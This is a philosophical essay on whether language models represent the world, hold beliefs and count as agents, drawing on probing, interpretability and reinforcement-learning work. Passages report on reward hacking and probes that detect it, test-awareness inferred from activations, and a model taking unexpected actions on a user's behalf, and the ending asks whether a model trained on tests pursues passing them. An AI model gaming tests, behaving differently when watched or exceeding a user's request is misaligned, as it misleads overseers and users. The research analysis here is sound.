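Jerry Fodor held that a representation must help cause what the system does. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a probe by itself shows only that a network's activations correlate with some information. To find out whether the network relies on that information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected from their supposed content.

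Suppose Black opens with F5, which turns the disc on E5 from white to black. White can now play D6, F4 or F6. F6 is legal only because the black disc on E5 lies between it and White's disc on D4. If E5 were still white, F6 would be illegal, while C5, E3 and G5 would become legal. To test whether a pattern of activations represents the disc on E5, a researcher can change the pattern from "black" to "white", keep the list of moves the same, and check whether the model's predictions shift from F6 towards C5, E3 and G5.

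Li and colleagues made edits of this kind, and the model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal in the actual game. The method also worked for positions that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which is strong evidence against the idea that the activations only record moves.

Researchers have found similar evidence for grammar. Given "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the apparent representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

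Goldstein and Levinstein report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general principles, to get from the board to a move. They accept that this may make its behaviour look less psychological. But a chess player who relies on thousands of remembered patterns still knows where the pieces are. The finding weakens the case that the model reasons about the board in a familiar way, which was another of Fodor's requirements, more than it weakens the case that the model represents the board.

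### What is the state about?

An intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing what the state represents. According to structural theories, a representation mirrors the relations among the things it represents, as the distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After seeing examples of only north and east, the model could also answer for south and west. It adapted when the researchers rotated all the directions together, so it could not have been relying on memorised answers.

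That evidence comes from outputs, but Gurnee and Tegmark also found structure in activations. They used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and the results closely matched real geography and chronology.

Structure alone can't determine what a state represents, though. A model that performs equally well on a rotated grid has learned how the directions relate to each other, but those relations don't determine which direction is north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and suggest combining structure with other conditions.

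According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because past selection favoured it for tracking that thing. For example, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and selection favoured it because toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a selective process, since it keeps the weights that reduce error. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while adjustments in training are not. That seems right, because on these theories a state's function depends on why the state persisted, not on how it first arose.

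A pattern with a function can also be mistaken. If its function is to track the disc on E5, it is mistaken when it indicates black and the disc is white. Li and colleagues deliberately produced such mistakes with their edits. The probes' 1.7% error rate is harder to interpret, because when a probe's output doesn't match the board, the error is either in the model's representation or in the probe's reading of it. One could tell which by checking whether the model's predictions fit the colour the probe reported.

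What counts as a mistake still depends on how we describe the function. A toad that snaps at a dark pellet has made a mistake if its state represents food, but not if its state represents small, dark, moving things, as Karen Neander thought. The E5 pattern raises a similar question, because training favoured it for improving predictions of the next move. A black disc on E5 makes different moves legal or illegal depending on the rest of the board, but all those cases share the disc's colour. This makes it difficult to say that the pattern represents only which moves are likely.

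### Reading current models

A probe requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for, which is easier for a board than for a conversation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a method that avoids this. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They scored the pair by

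$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

and reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Nothing in this score requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text.

One of their cases looks like a mistaken representation. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

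Dretske's account of error fits this case well. He thought a state represents what it carried information about during learning, so it can be wrong later. The prompts in the faulty data really had started out in another language, but those in later conversations had not. This interpretation depends on the descriptions being right, and the method sometimes invents details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

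They also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, they changed every reference to a rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, so the descriptions seem to capture something the model uses, but incompletely.

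Other tools start from the network's own parts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts at intermediate layers by measuring how small changes in activations affect later ones. Their version better revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models' behavior. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. If so, a model that fails to produce a fact may still contain it.

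Some descriptions of such results go beyond the evidence. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task, and probes that detect it. This is useful for catching the behaviour, but the signal is only evidence that the model contains information about its cheating, and "know" implies something more like belief.

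It is unclear how much these tools will reveal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that may produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team in 2025. Lindsey reports that turning activations into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on it, but he does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They are wanted partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

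Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. Many researchers came to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks that they misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of weights, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. We can find out whether one pattern tracks a disc or a user's first language without settling this question or understanding the whole network, but we might need to understand much more of the network to find out how all its representations fit together.

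### Only text, only prediction, only memory?

Critics have argued that a language model cannot represent the world, whatever patterns researchers find in it, because it has never had any contact with it. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually impersonates one of the people. It manages small talk, but if the other person invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus cannot connect the words to the object because it has never seen anything like it.

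Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the causal connection can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and these texts change a model. A representation also doesn't have to be an effect of what it represents. A drop in air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer reading, and the reading represents the storm even though neither causes the other.

Goldstein and Levinstein also think the octopus might infer what lies behind the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. In support, they cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect how likely each hidden state was given the sequence so far, even though only the outputs had appeared in training. Othello-GPT is weaker evidence because a list of moves determines everything about an Othello position, whereas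 a description of a catapult leaves out a great deal. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether the octopus represents the catapult.

Many current models also process images, and some control robots, so an objection that applies only to text-only systems doesn't cover them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, would still point to a difference, since people learn language by acting in the world and taking part in shared practices. They also note that Bender and Koller's argument assumes that meaning depends on relations to outside things and on what speakers intend to communicate. Learning from text is less of an obstacle on theories that explain a word's meaning by its relations to other words or by the inferences it supports.

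Bender and colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots", in a paper that many readers take to argue that these systems merely predict words. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a system only predicts because it was trained to predict. The inference fails because developers give most models later training for other purposes, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, but a bird building a nest is not only reproducing. Representing physics may help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook, just as representing the board helps Othello-GPT predict moves.

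Freire and colleagues defend the metaphor against this reading. They say its point is that fluent language alone is poor evidence of understanding, not that models lack capacities or internal structure. In that form, the argument is compatible with all the findings from probes and interventions, but it challenges anyone who infers understanding from representation without further evidence.

One objection is that models may only have memorised their answers. They would still have representations in the weakest sense, since a memorised answer carries information, but a list of memorised answers would be a poor world model. In reply, Goldstein and Levinstein point to a study of a network trained to add on a cycle of numbers, where, as on a clock, 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early in training, the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as expected if it had memorised the examples.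 After 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new examples too. Researchers examined the network and found that it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding them as angles.

Othello-GPT passed a similar test. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers left all games that began with one of the four out of the training data. The model did just as well on these games as on the others. The test is easier than it sounds, because different openings can lead to the same position. For example, F5, F6, E6 produces the same board as E6, F6, F5. But the lists of moves are still different, so a model that had memorised lists would not be helped by the shared positions.

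Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version of the objection, in which models generalise, but only to cases similar to their training data. Small changes in wording can make performance collapse, which supports this version. A model that generalises in one domain may not generalise in others, so researchers have to answer the objection separately for each ability.

### A theorem about general agents

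All this evidence comes from particular networks, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a world model. By this they mean a prediction of what each action will lead to in each state, not just a representation of the current state like Othello-GPT's board. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists other uses of the term, including for video generators and learned simulators.

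Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that some series of actions can lead from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and follows a fixed policy that takes a goal as input. A goal may require several steps in order and may allow alternatives. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. They make no assumptions about the agent's training, internal design or rationality.

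The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer who doesn't know this gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot succeeds if it steps on a blue mat and the door then opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or if it steps on a red mat and the door then opens more than 60 times. A competent robot will step on the red mat, because more than 60 openings is more likely. The observer then repeats the question with higher numbers. At about 70 the robot switches to the blue mat, and the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. By asking similar questions about every action in every state, the observer recovers a complete world model from the robot's choices.

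An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, this formula gives the following limits on the error.

| Longest goals, in steps | Perfect robot | Succeeds at least half as often as possible | Succeeds at least a tenth as often as possible |
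|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.02 |

So even a robot that usually fails must encode the door's behaviour accurately if it maintains its modest success rate over very long tasks. Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the limit on the error for a perfect robot with 101-step goals is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the robot may encode almost nothing about how rare the event is. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is good only at achieving things with its next action, its policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities.

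In their experiments, the method also recovered accurate world models from agents well below the required competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond deterministic agents that fully observe their environment, and proves a version for less general agents.

This is consistent with the example of Bellot and colleagues' medical system, whose past choices fit two different world models, because the observers have different evidence. Bellot and colleagues' observer could only watch the system pursue one goal with one group of patients. Richens and colleagues' observer can give the agent any of an enormous number of goals, including ones nobody would normally set, and see what it does.

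The theorem concerns only which action the agent takes for each history and goal, so it does not show that the agent has beliefs, or even an internal state that represents the door. A table listing the right action for every case would satisfy it, just as Block's table of conversations would pass for a person. The table would contain the information about the door, but not in a separate state that one could edit to change all the relevant choices together, as Li and colleagues did with the board. An interpretationist might not mind, since a system that chooses correctly across thousands of goals acts just as if it believed that the door opens 70% of the time. For a realist, the theorem is a reason to look for a world model inside a capable agent, but finding out what form the model takes requires examining the agent itself.

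### When is a representation a belief?

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024, which Friedman and Duede summarise:

- Accuracy: the representation should be true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should fit logically with the system's other representations.
- Uniformity: the system should represent truth in the same way across different subjects.
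- Use: it should help to guide what the system does.

These standards explain why the thermostat has no beliefs. Its reading is usually accurate and the thermostat uses it, but the thermostat has no other representations for the reading to fit with, and it represents only temperature. Othello-GPT does better on coherence, since its representations of 64 squares make up a board, but it also covers only one subject.

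In general language models, researchers have looked for a pattern of activations that separates true sentences from false ones on any topic. They train a probe on examples such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled false. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not".

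Work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found two relevant directions in the activations: $t_G$, which separates true from false sentences in general, and $t_P$, which does so in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences. In simplified form, a sentence's activation differs from the average by

$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't tell the two directions apart, so it may learn their sum, $t_G + t_P$. On a negated sentence its score is then $\tau(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2)$. If both directions are equally strong, the score is always 0, and if $t_P$ is stronger, the probe labels true sentences false.

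Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a truth direction that carries over between sets of sentences, and that changing activations along it can make a model treat a false statement as true. This is good evidence of accuracy and uniformity. But a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, since most true sentences in such tests are also widely believed. To rule this out, researchers would need to test sentences that are true but not widely believed by experts, or widely believed but false.

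Coherence is more doubtful. Goldstein and Levinstein mention models that handle "A is B" but fail on "B is A", and models that navigate well although their internal maps are incoherent. People can also be inconsistent, so occasional failures don't rule out belief, but a system that often missed such simple connections would hardly have a unified picture of the world. Friedman and Duede report that the evidence on use remains unclear.

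Friedman and Duede think that even a state that met all four standards might be what Michael Bratman called acceptance rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled in court, and reason from it consistently, without believing it. She would not rely on it when deciding whether to lend him her savings. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too crude to detect this difference, and that researchers need to observe what a model does in many situations.

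Friedman and Duede's comparison with research on weakly electric fish challenges Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that "perfect internal access" to language models can make up for limited evidence about their behaviour. These fish sense their surroundings through electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

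The argument shows that internal evidence is often insufficient, but it does not show that behavioural evidence should replace it. Looking inside Bellot and colleagues' medical system, for example, might reveal which of the two world models it has. Friedman and Duede accept that research on mechanisms is worth pursuing, though they think scientists could answer many practical questions while largely ignoring whether models have mental states.

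Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work suggests how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Their descriptions sometimes indicated that a model suspected it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers could not check this directly, so they varied the situation. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in actual tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. A similar experiment could help separate belief from acceptance by changing the evidence for a claim in some trials and the stakes in others, while monitoring the same internal state. Researchers can easily change the evidence by adding to the prompt, but to raise the stakes for a system, they have to know what, if anything, it is trying to gain or avoid.

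## Does learning from reward make a system an agent?

A system that learns from reward appears to have something to gain. Machine learning researchers routinely call such systems agents, but they seldom use the word for a spam filter trained on labelled examples. Whether the two really differ in agency depends on how learning relates to action. According to Dretske's theory of action, a system can act only if it has learned to do so.

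### A bird and a red pellet

For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought governs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one, likes the taste and pecks at more, until the visual state by itself sets off the pecking. An output of type $B$, here pecking, is an action if three things are true of the system:

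- It has internal states of some type $R$ that correlate with a feature $E$ of its environment.
- It learns to produce $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
- It learns this partly because $R$-states correlate with $E$.

If the visual state had correlated with shadows instead, pecking at those moments would have brought the bird no reward and the connection would not have formed. So the fact that the state indicates red pellets helps explain why it now causes pecking. Dretske concluded that the state is a simple belief that a red pellet is there, and that this belief causes the pecking because of what it is about. His theory also seems to give the right answer about the man whose nerves make him spill tea on a colleague's papers. Ruining papers played no part in how the man came to shake, so the shaking is not an action.

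Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could have set it up. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as acting, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying, and it does show only that the requirement gives the results we want. Räz (2016) gives a reason for the requirement in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour has to be its own, and Räz thinks a system comes to own a mechanism only by learning what works. One of his examples is a program that has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. As the program learns which arrow goes with which move, its designers decide less of what it does.

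Pettit's bottle-lifting robot is not an agent by this standard, because its designers fixed every connection between what it registers and what it does. Anyone who thinks the robot is clearly an agent will count this result against the learning requirement. A defender of the requirement can reply that the robot only carries out its designers' solution to the problem of fallen bottles.

### Why AlexNet is a problem

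Butlin agrees with Dretske that agency requires learning, but thinks that Dretske's conditions are still too permissive. They would count AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, as an agent. During training, some pattern of activations comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training then preserves the weights that lead from the pattern to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet Butlin thinks that it pursues no goal. It has the function of sorting images, but having a function is not enough to make something an agent, as the heart shows.

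Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning, so he would not have accepted AlexNet as genuinely intelligent. Butlin finds this argument surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in an earlier book.

What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any reason to care what happens next. Its answer to one image has no effect on the next, and the feedback simply gives the correct label. A system that learns a video game by reinforcement has to find its way to situations in which it can score. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

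1. It responds selectively to its inputs, and learning is part of the process that makes it do so.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about which inputs follow from which outputs influences the process, and that the process has the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

An output has instrumental value if it helps bring about something else. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which few people find rewarding but which has value because it leads to coffee.

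### How credit moves backwards

Butlin's main example of a system that meets both conditions is DQN, which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ that it could take in a state $s$. The number stands for the total reward to expect after that action, with later rewards counting for less. Nobody tells DQN the true value. Instead, it corrects each estimate by means of the temporal-difference error:

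$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that followed the action, $s'$ is the new state, and $a'$ is the action that currently looks best in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The error is what the action now seems to be worth minus the system's old estimate. The system then adds a fraction of the error to that estimate, and this fraction is called the learning rate.

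Suppose a game begins with a choice between a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key scores 0 points and opens a room with a chest, and opening the chest scores 10 points and ends the game. Every estimate starts at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5.

In the first game the system happens to take the key. It receives no reward and the chest still has an estimated value of 0, so the error is 0 and the key's value stays at 0. Then it opens the chest. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the chest's value rises to 5. In the second game it takes the key again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's value rises to 2.25, although taking the key has never scored a point. The coin can never be worth more than 1, so the system will prefer the key from here on.

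| | Value of taking the key | Value of opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0 | 5 |
| After game 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After game 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 9 | 10 |

The system has to take the key twice before what it has learned favors doing so, which is why such systems choose some actions at random while learning.

Haas compares temporal-difference learning to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the forecaster can correct Monday's method without waiting for Saturday. Mammals may learn in a similar way. Work in the mid-1990s found that the temporal-difference algorithm closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than expected.

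If $\gamma$ were 0, the key's value would stay at 0 and the system would learn to choose the coin. It would still be learning from reward, but what happened after the key could not affect the value it gave the key. So on Butlin's view, learning from reward is not enough for agency.

A system doesn't need this particular formula either. The R-Max algorithm records which state follows each action and how much reward each state brings, then calculates the best sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead. Butlin has argued elsewhere that systems that look ahead with a model can even act for reasons. Another method, Monte Carlo control, plays many complete games and averages the total reward that came after each action. It never records that the key leads to the chest. Butlin still counts it as sufficient for agency, since the key's average is high only because of what the key leads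 to.

### Slot machines, route planners and frozen networks

Computer scientists call a choice among options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem. For example, a news site might use a program that tries three headlines for a story and learns from readers' clicks which works best. The headline that one reader sees doesn't change what the next reader is like, so the program has no later situations to prepare for. Butlin concludes that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents.

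This verdict seems too strict. Unlike AlexNet, the headline program never receives the correct answer, and it repeats an output because of what that output brought about. It resembles Dretske's bird in this respect, and the bird's pellets also taste good at once. Butlin could answer that the bird can also learn to get pellets that take several steps to reach. That is probably true, but then the pecking counts as an action because of what the bird could have learned in other cases, not because of how it learned to peck.

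A route planner that searches a map supplied by its programmer fails Butlin's test even if it can look hundreds of turns ahead, because it has learned nothing and depends almost entirely on what the programmer knew.

Butlin prefers to explain agency in terms of actions, which he takes to be outputs with the right kind of causal history. On this view, DQN becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after training. Engineers often freeze a system's weights once it performs well enough, which stops it learning. If agency were instead defined by the ability to learn in the right way, DQN would be an agent before its first game, while it still moves at random, and would cease to be one when training stopped.

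The conditions are otherwise easy to meet. The program that learned to prefer the key meets both, though it stores only three numbers. Butlin is looking for the minimum that separates agents from everything else, and he says that a goal in his sense differs from a goal that someone has in mind.

### Language models before and after reward

A language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent by Butlin's test. In training, its predictions don't affect the text that comes next, so it can't learn to make them for their effects. When it later writes long passages, each word becomes part of the next input, but the model never learned to choose a word for its effect on what it could write afterwards.

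Training on human preferences is harder to classify. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a decision problem with a single step. The model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one score, and the episode ends. This makes it a bandit problem with a different prompt each time. But if each token counts as an action, an opening sentence that promises three examples can lead to reward through the examples that follow, much as the key does through the chest. Butlin's condition requires interaction with an environment, so whether the model meets it depends on whether the model's own growing text counts as part of its environment. Abel and colleagues would recognise this as a choice about where to draw the boundary.

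Training with tools removes most of the doubt. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a model that takes an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explores more than 200 web addresses. Its search queries determine which pages it gets to read, and reward comes only from the outcome. In a correct run of $T$ steps, step $i$ receives

$$r \times \gamma^{\,T-i}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the outcome. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, say, the opening step of a successful 10-step run would receive 0.63 of the reward, and the opening step of a successful 23-step run only 0.32. The model therefore learns to prefer openings that lead to short successful searches.

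Many developers give every step of an attempt the same credit. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes training in more than 10,000 software environments. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward. If one of four attempts to fix a bug succeeds and earns 1, it scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25. *TRACE* (2026) points out that comparing whole attempts cannot separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones in the same attempt. Training therefore makes a pointless search in the successful attempt more likely, along with the correct fix.

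This is a weaker form of sensitivity than DQN's, but it resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts. Over many tasks, pointless searches should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their credit tends to cancel out, while the credit for helpful steps remains. Some developers also assign credit to individual steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) lists several such methods, including one by Xi and colleagues that uses temporal-difference estimates.

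Models trained on long tasks with tools therefore meet Butlin's condition, at least for the behaviour that this training shaped. Much of what they do still comes from predicting text. Reward may well explain why such a model runs a test before editing a program. But it probably opens a letter with "Dear Sir or Madam" because many letters begin that way, and on Butlin's account that output would hardly be an action.

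Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. The explanation is plausible, but it is untested because the paper reports no comparison with a model trained differently.

### Why history might matter

Butlin relies on the past because of a view of function that teleosemantic theories also use. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only that is its function. The view needs some restriction, because things can persist through their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose, for instance, may persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it.

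The philosopher Nicholas Shea deals with such cases by listing the processes that do create functions: natural selection, contributions to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this list to language models. On his account, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour in the past.

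Butlin assigns functions to parts and features of a system, such as a heart or a combination of weights, and goals to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with an environment over an episode. On this account, a system has a goal if its learning process uses information about what followed its outputs to change the system in ways that tend to bring more reward. The goal gives a standard for judging what the system does, so taking the coin is a mistake for a system whose training rewarded total points, even if every part of it is working normally. It doesn't follow that the system internally represents points, or that it would pursue them in a new setting.

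### Copying an agent

Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every state of a game and train another network, by supervised learning, to give the same outputs. The copy plays exactly as DQN does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. DQN presses a button because pressing it led to points, while the copy presses it because that was the correct answer in its training data. The points explain the copy's behaviour only by explaining where the data came from. Butlin says that talk of instrumental value would be "merely an interpretative gloss" on what the copy learned.

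Developers now make copies of this sort routinely, and call the process distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes supervised training, reinforcement learning and "on-policy distillation" as the standard recipe. In on-policy distillation the student model writes its own text, and a teacher model provides the feedback. In the version that *GLM-5* describes, the feedback on each token is

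$$\log \frac{\text{probability the teacher gives the token}}{\text{probability the student gives the token}}$$

A token scores 0.69 if the teacher assigns it probability 0.6 and the student 0.3, and −1.39 if those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. The student's outputs change its later inputs, unlike AlexNet's. But a token's score does not depend on how the attempt turns out, just as the key would get no credit with $\gamma$ at 0. This stage is therefore not sensitive to instrumental value in Butlin's sense.

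GLM-5 still has the history that Butlin's test requires, because its teachers were earlier versions of the same model and it had learned from reward before the distillation. A small model trained only on a larger model's outputs would lack that history, so it would not be an agent by this test, even if it searched the same pages and fixed the same bugs as its teacher.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how functions work in biology. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses the example of cats' whiskers, which exist because whiskered cats left more offspring. A newborn kitten's whiskers have a function even though selection has not yet acted on that kitten. Perhaps a student model inherits a goal from its teacher as the kitten inherits the function of its whiskers. Butlin could object that supervised learning would copy a hopeless policy as faithfully as a good one, but reproduction also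 copies harmful mutations faithfully. Biological functions depend on successful animals being copied more often, and developers likewise choose successful models as teachers.

Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations of an algorithm, but a company that offers a language model to the public runs copies of its weights on many machines that took no part in the training. If frozen systems are still agents, then on his account these copies must inherit the original's training history. Copying the weights that reward produced is different from training new weights to give matching outputs, but it is less clear why agency should depend on that difference.

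### Swampman

Davidson described a more extreme duplicate in 1987. By pure chance, matter in a swamp forms a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person. The replica, Swampman, would walk to that person's home and fill the kettle, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Theories that explain content by past selection seem to imply that his thoughts are about nothing, a result that *Making AI Intelligible* calls "arguably bad". Butlin's theory implies that he is not acting when he fills the kettle.

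Butlin accepts this, and Shea accepts the same point about representational content. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea holds that a new Swampman would not *immediately* have settled representational content. He could acquire it later, because learning from feedback and keeping oneself alive can create functions without evolution. If Swampman burns his hand on the kettle and is more careful next time, he already has a little history of the right kind. This makes the verdict easier to accept, but it still means that Swampman's movements when he makes his first cup of tea merely happen to him, like a fall down the stairs, while exactly similar movements a month later are an action.

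An accidental duplicate is easy to describe in software. Suppose someone fills a network with random weights and, against astronomical odds, gets exactly those of a trained DQN. No test of the two networks could tell them apart, because they differ only in how they came about.

### Do only present causes matter?

The rival view is that whether something acts depends on what is going on in it now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions, that is, to work out what would happen if one did this or that. Swampman has this ability as soon as he exists. The route planner may have it too, even though it learns nothing, if working out where each turn leads counts as modelling the outcomes of its own actions. DQN may lack it, since it rates each move without working out where it would lead. Whether a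 distilled copy has the ability depends on what the copying produced inside it.

Butlin replies that views of this kind don't easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet. Neither system does much reasoning before it produces an output. DQN computes a number for each possible move, AlexNet computes one for each possible label, and both pick the highest. But they produce these outputs for very different reasons, and Butlin thinks only their histories show this.

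Someone who cares only about present causes can answer by denying that DQN is an agent and treating it as a very good set of reflexes. Their other option is to say that DQN's numbers represent future reward, while AlexNet's represent what is in a picture. That answer requires a theory of representation that doesn't itself appeal to training. Structural theories are the obvious candidates, but DQN is an awkward case for them because a single number per move has very little structure.

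The present-cause view is more convincing about exact duplicates. If two networks have the same weights and run in the same surroundings, they will behave identically, and it is odd to say that only one of them is acting. A system's history could still be good evidence of agency, much as List treats successful prediction as evidence of it.

A history of learning from reward is useful evidence of agency because real copies of reward-trained systems are rarely exact. A network that has only imitated another learns what to do in the states its teacher visited. After one small mistake it may reach a state the teacher never did, and nothing in its training covers how to recover. A system that learned from reward has made many such mistakes itself and learned from what followed. On-policy distillation reduces the problem by having the student produce its own text, mistakes included. Moonshot AI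 prefers reward to imitation for training its research model for a related reason. It says that models trained on demonstrations generalise poorly when their tools change.

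## Does a trained model pursue what it was rewarded for?

Learning from reward may be enough to make a system an agent, but knowing what the system was rewarded for isn't enough to know its goal. Suppose developers train a language model to repair faulty programs. They want software that works, but their training program can't check that directly, so it runs a set of tests on each repaired program and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. By the end of training, the model repairs most programs correctly. It might be trying to produce working software, pass the tests or get a high reward, or it might not be trying to do anything.

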